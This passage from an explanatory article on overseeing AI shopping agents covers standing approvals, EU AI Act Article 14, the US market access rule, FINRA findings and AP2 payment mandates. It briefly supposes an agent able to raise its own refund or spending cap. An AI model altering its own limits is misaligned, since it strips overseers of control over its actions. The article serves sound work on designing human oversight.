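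If the shop writes to the manufacturer every week, someone will want to stop approving each message. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine operations but wants each one tied to a specific command, argument pattern or resource, and easy to revoke. High-risk operations should be ineligible or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. A standing approval for "plain-text messages to this manufacturer, for 30 days" would fit that advice, but one for "all emails" would be too broad because it removes human oversight from every message the agent sends.

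### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't require a person to approve each action. Under *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, monitor them, override their output, stop them and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone is a modest safeguard, because instructions don't prevent automation bias.

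A two-person check is mandatory only for high-risk systems that identify people remotely by biometrics. At least two competent people must confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these duties applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives their start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III as December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in regulated products, they start on August 2, 2028. Annex III covers areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, so it probably doesn't cover the shop's refund agent, but it could cover an agent that decided which customers may buy on credit.

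US securities law comes much closer to prescribing a hard code gate. The market access rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange. Their controls must be reasonably designed to reject:

- orders that would take a customer or the broker over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders of an inappropriate price or size, judged singly or over a short period
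- orders that appear to be duplicates

These controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so the broker cannot leave the financial limits to the customer who places the orders. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule makes no exception for orders written by software.

The rule doesn't bind the shop, but it's a good model for it. For example, the agent shouldn't be able to change its own daily cap. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, reports in *Market Access Rule* that some firms set limits at unreasonable levels, or had no adequate procedure for changing them during the day and restoring them afterwards. A shop that raises its refund cap for a holiday sale could easily forget to lower it again. Other firms relied on several separate controls without considering them together.

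### How payment protocols record consent

When a customer's own agent does the shopping, the shop needs evidence that the customer agreed to the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides it through mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase with the customer present works like this:

1. The shop signs a description of the basket and its price.
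2. The customer's agent prepares one mandate for the basket and another for the payment. A digest of the basket ties the payment to it.
3. A "trusted surface" shows both to the customer, who signs them. This must run on ordinary code and may not use a language model.
4. The shop and the payment companies check the mandates in ordinary code and return signed receipts.

If the customer is absent, she signs limits beforehand instead of a final basket. The agent later signs the purchase with its own key, and the shop and payment companies check it against her limits. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits she can set, including an amount range, permitted sellers, a total budget and a range of dates for the payment. In its worked example, the agent may spend up to $200 at one shop within an hour, and 13 seconds later it signs a payment of $199.

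The same document seems to use two different units for payment limits. It defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, so $200 is 20000, but its short example of an amount range gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. Software that read 20000 as dollars would permit a payment of $20,000. A strict schema that requires whole numbers would reject 100.50 and expose the confusion early.

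In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together are evidence of what the customer signed and what each party saw, but they can't show that the customer read what she signed. A customer who approves a basket without noticing that it contains the wrong kettle leaves the same signature as one who checked every item.

These standards are still changing. Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, where a working group led by Mastercard and Visa will develop it (Help Net Security, *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue*, 2026). The group also received Verifiable Intent, a framework from Mastercard and Google that *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* (The Paypers) describes as a tamper-proof log of the actions a user has authorised. AP2 has competitors, and *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS,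 2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are working to make their protocols compatible (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). A shop that accepts orders from agents will probably have to verify several kinds of mandate, and it should apply its own limits on price, stock and quantity to all of them.
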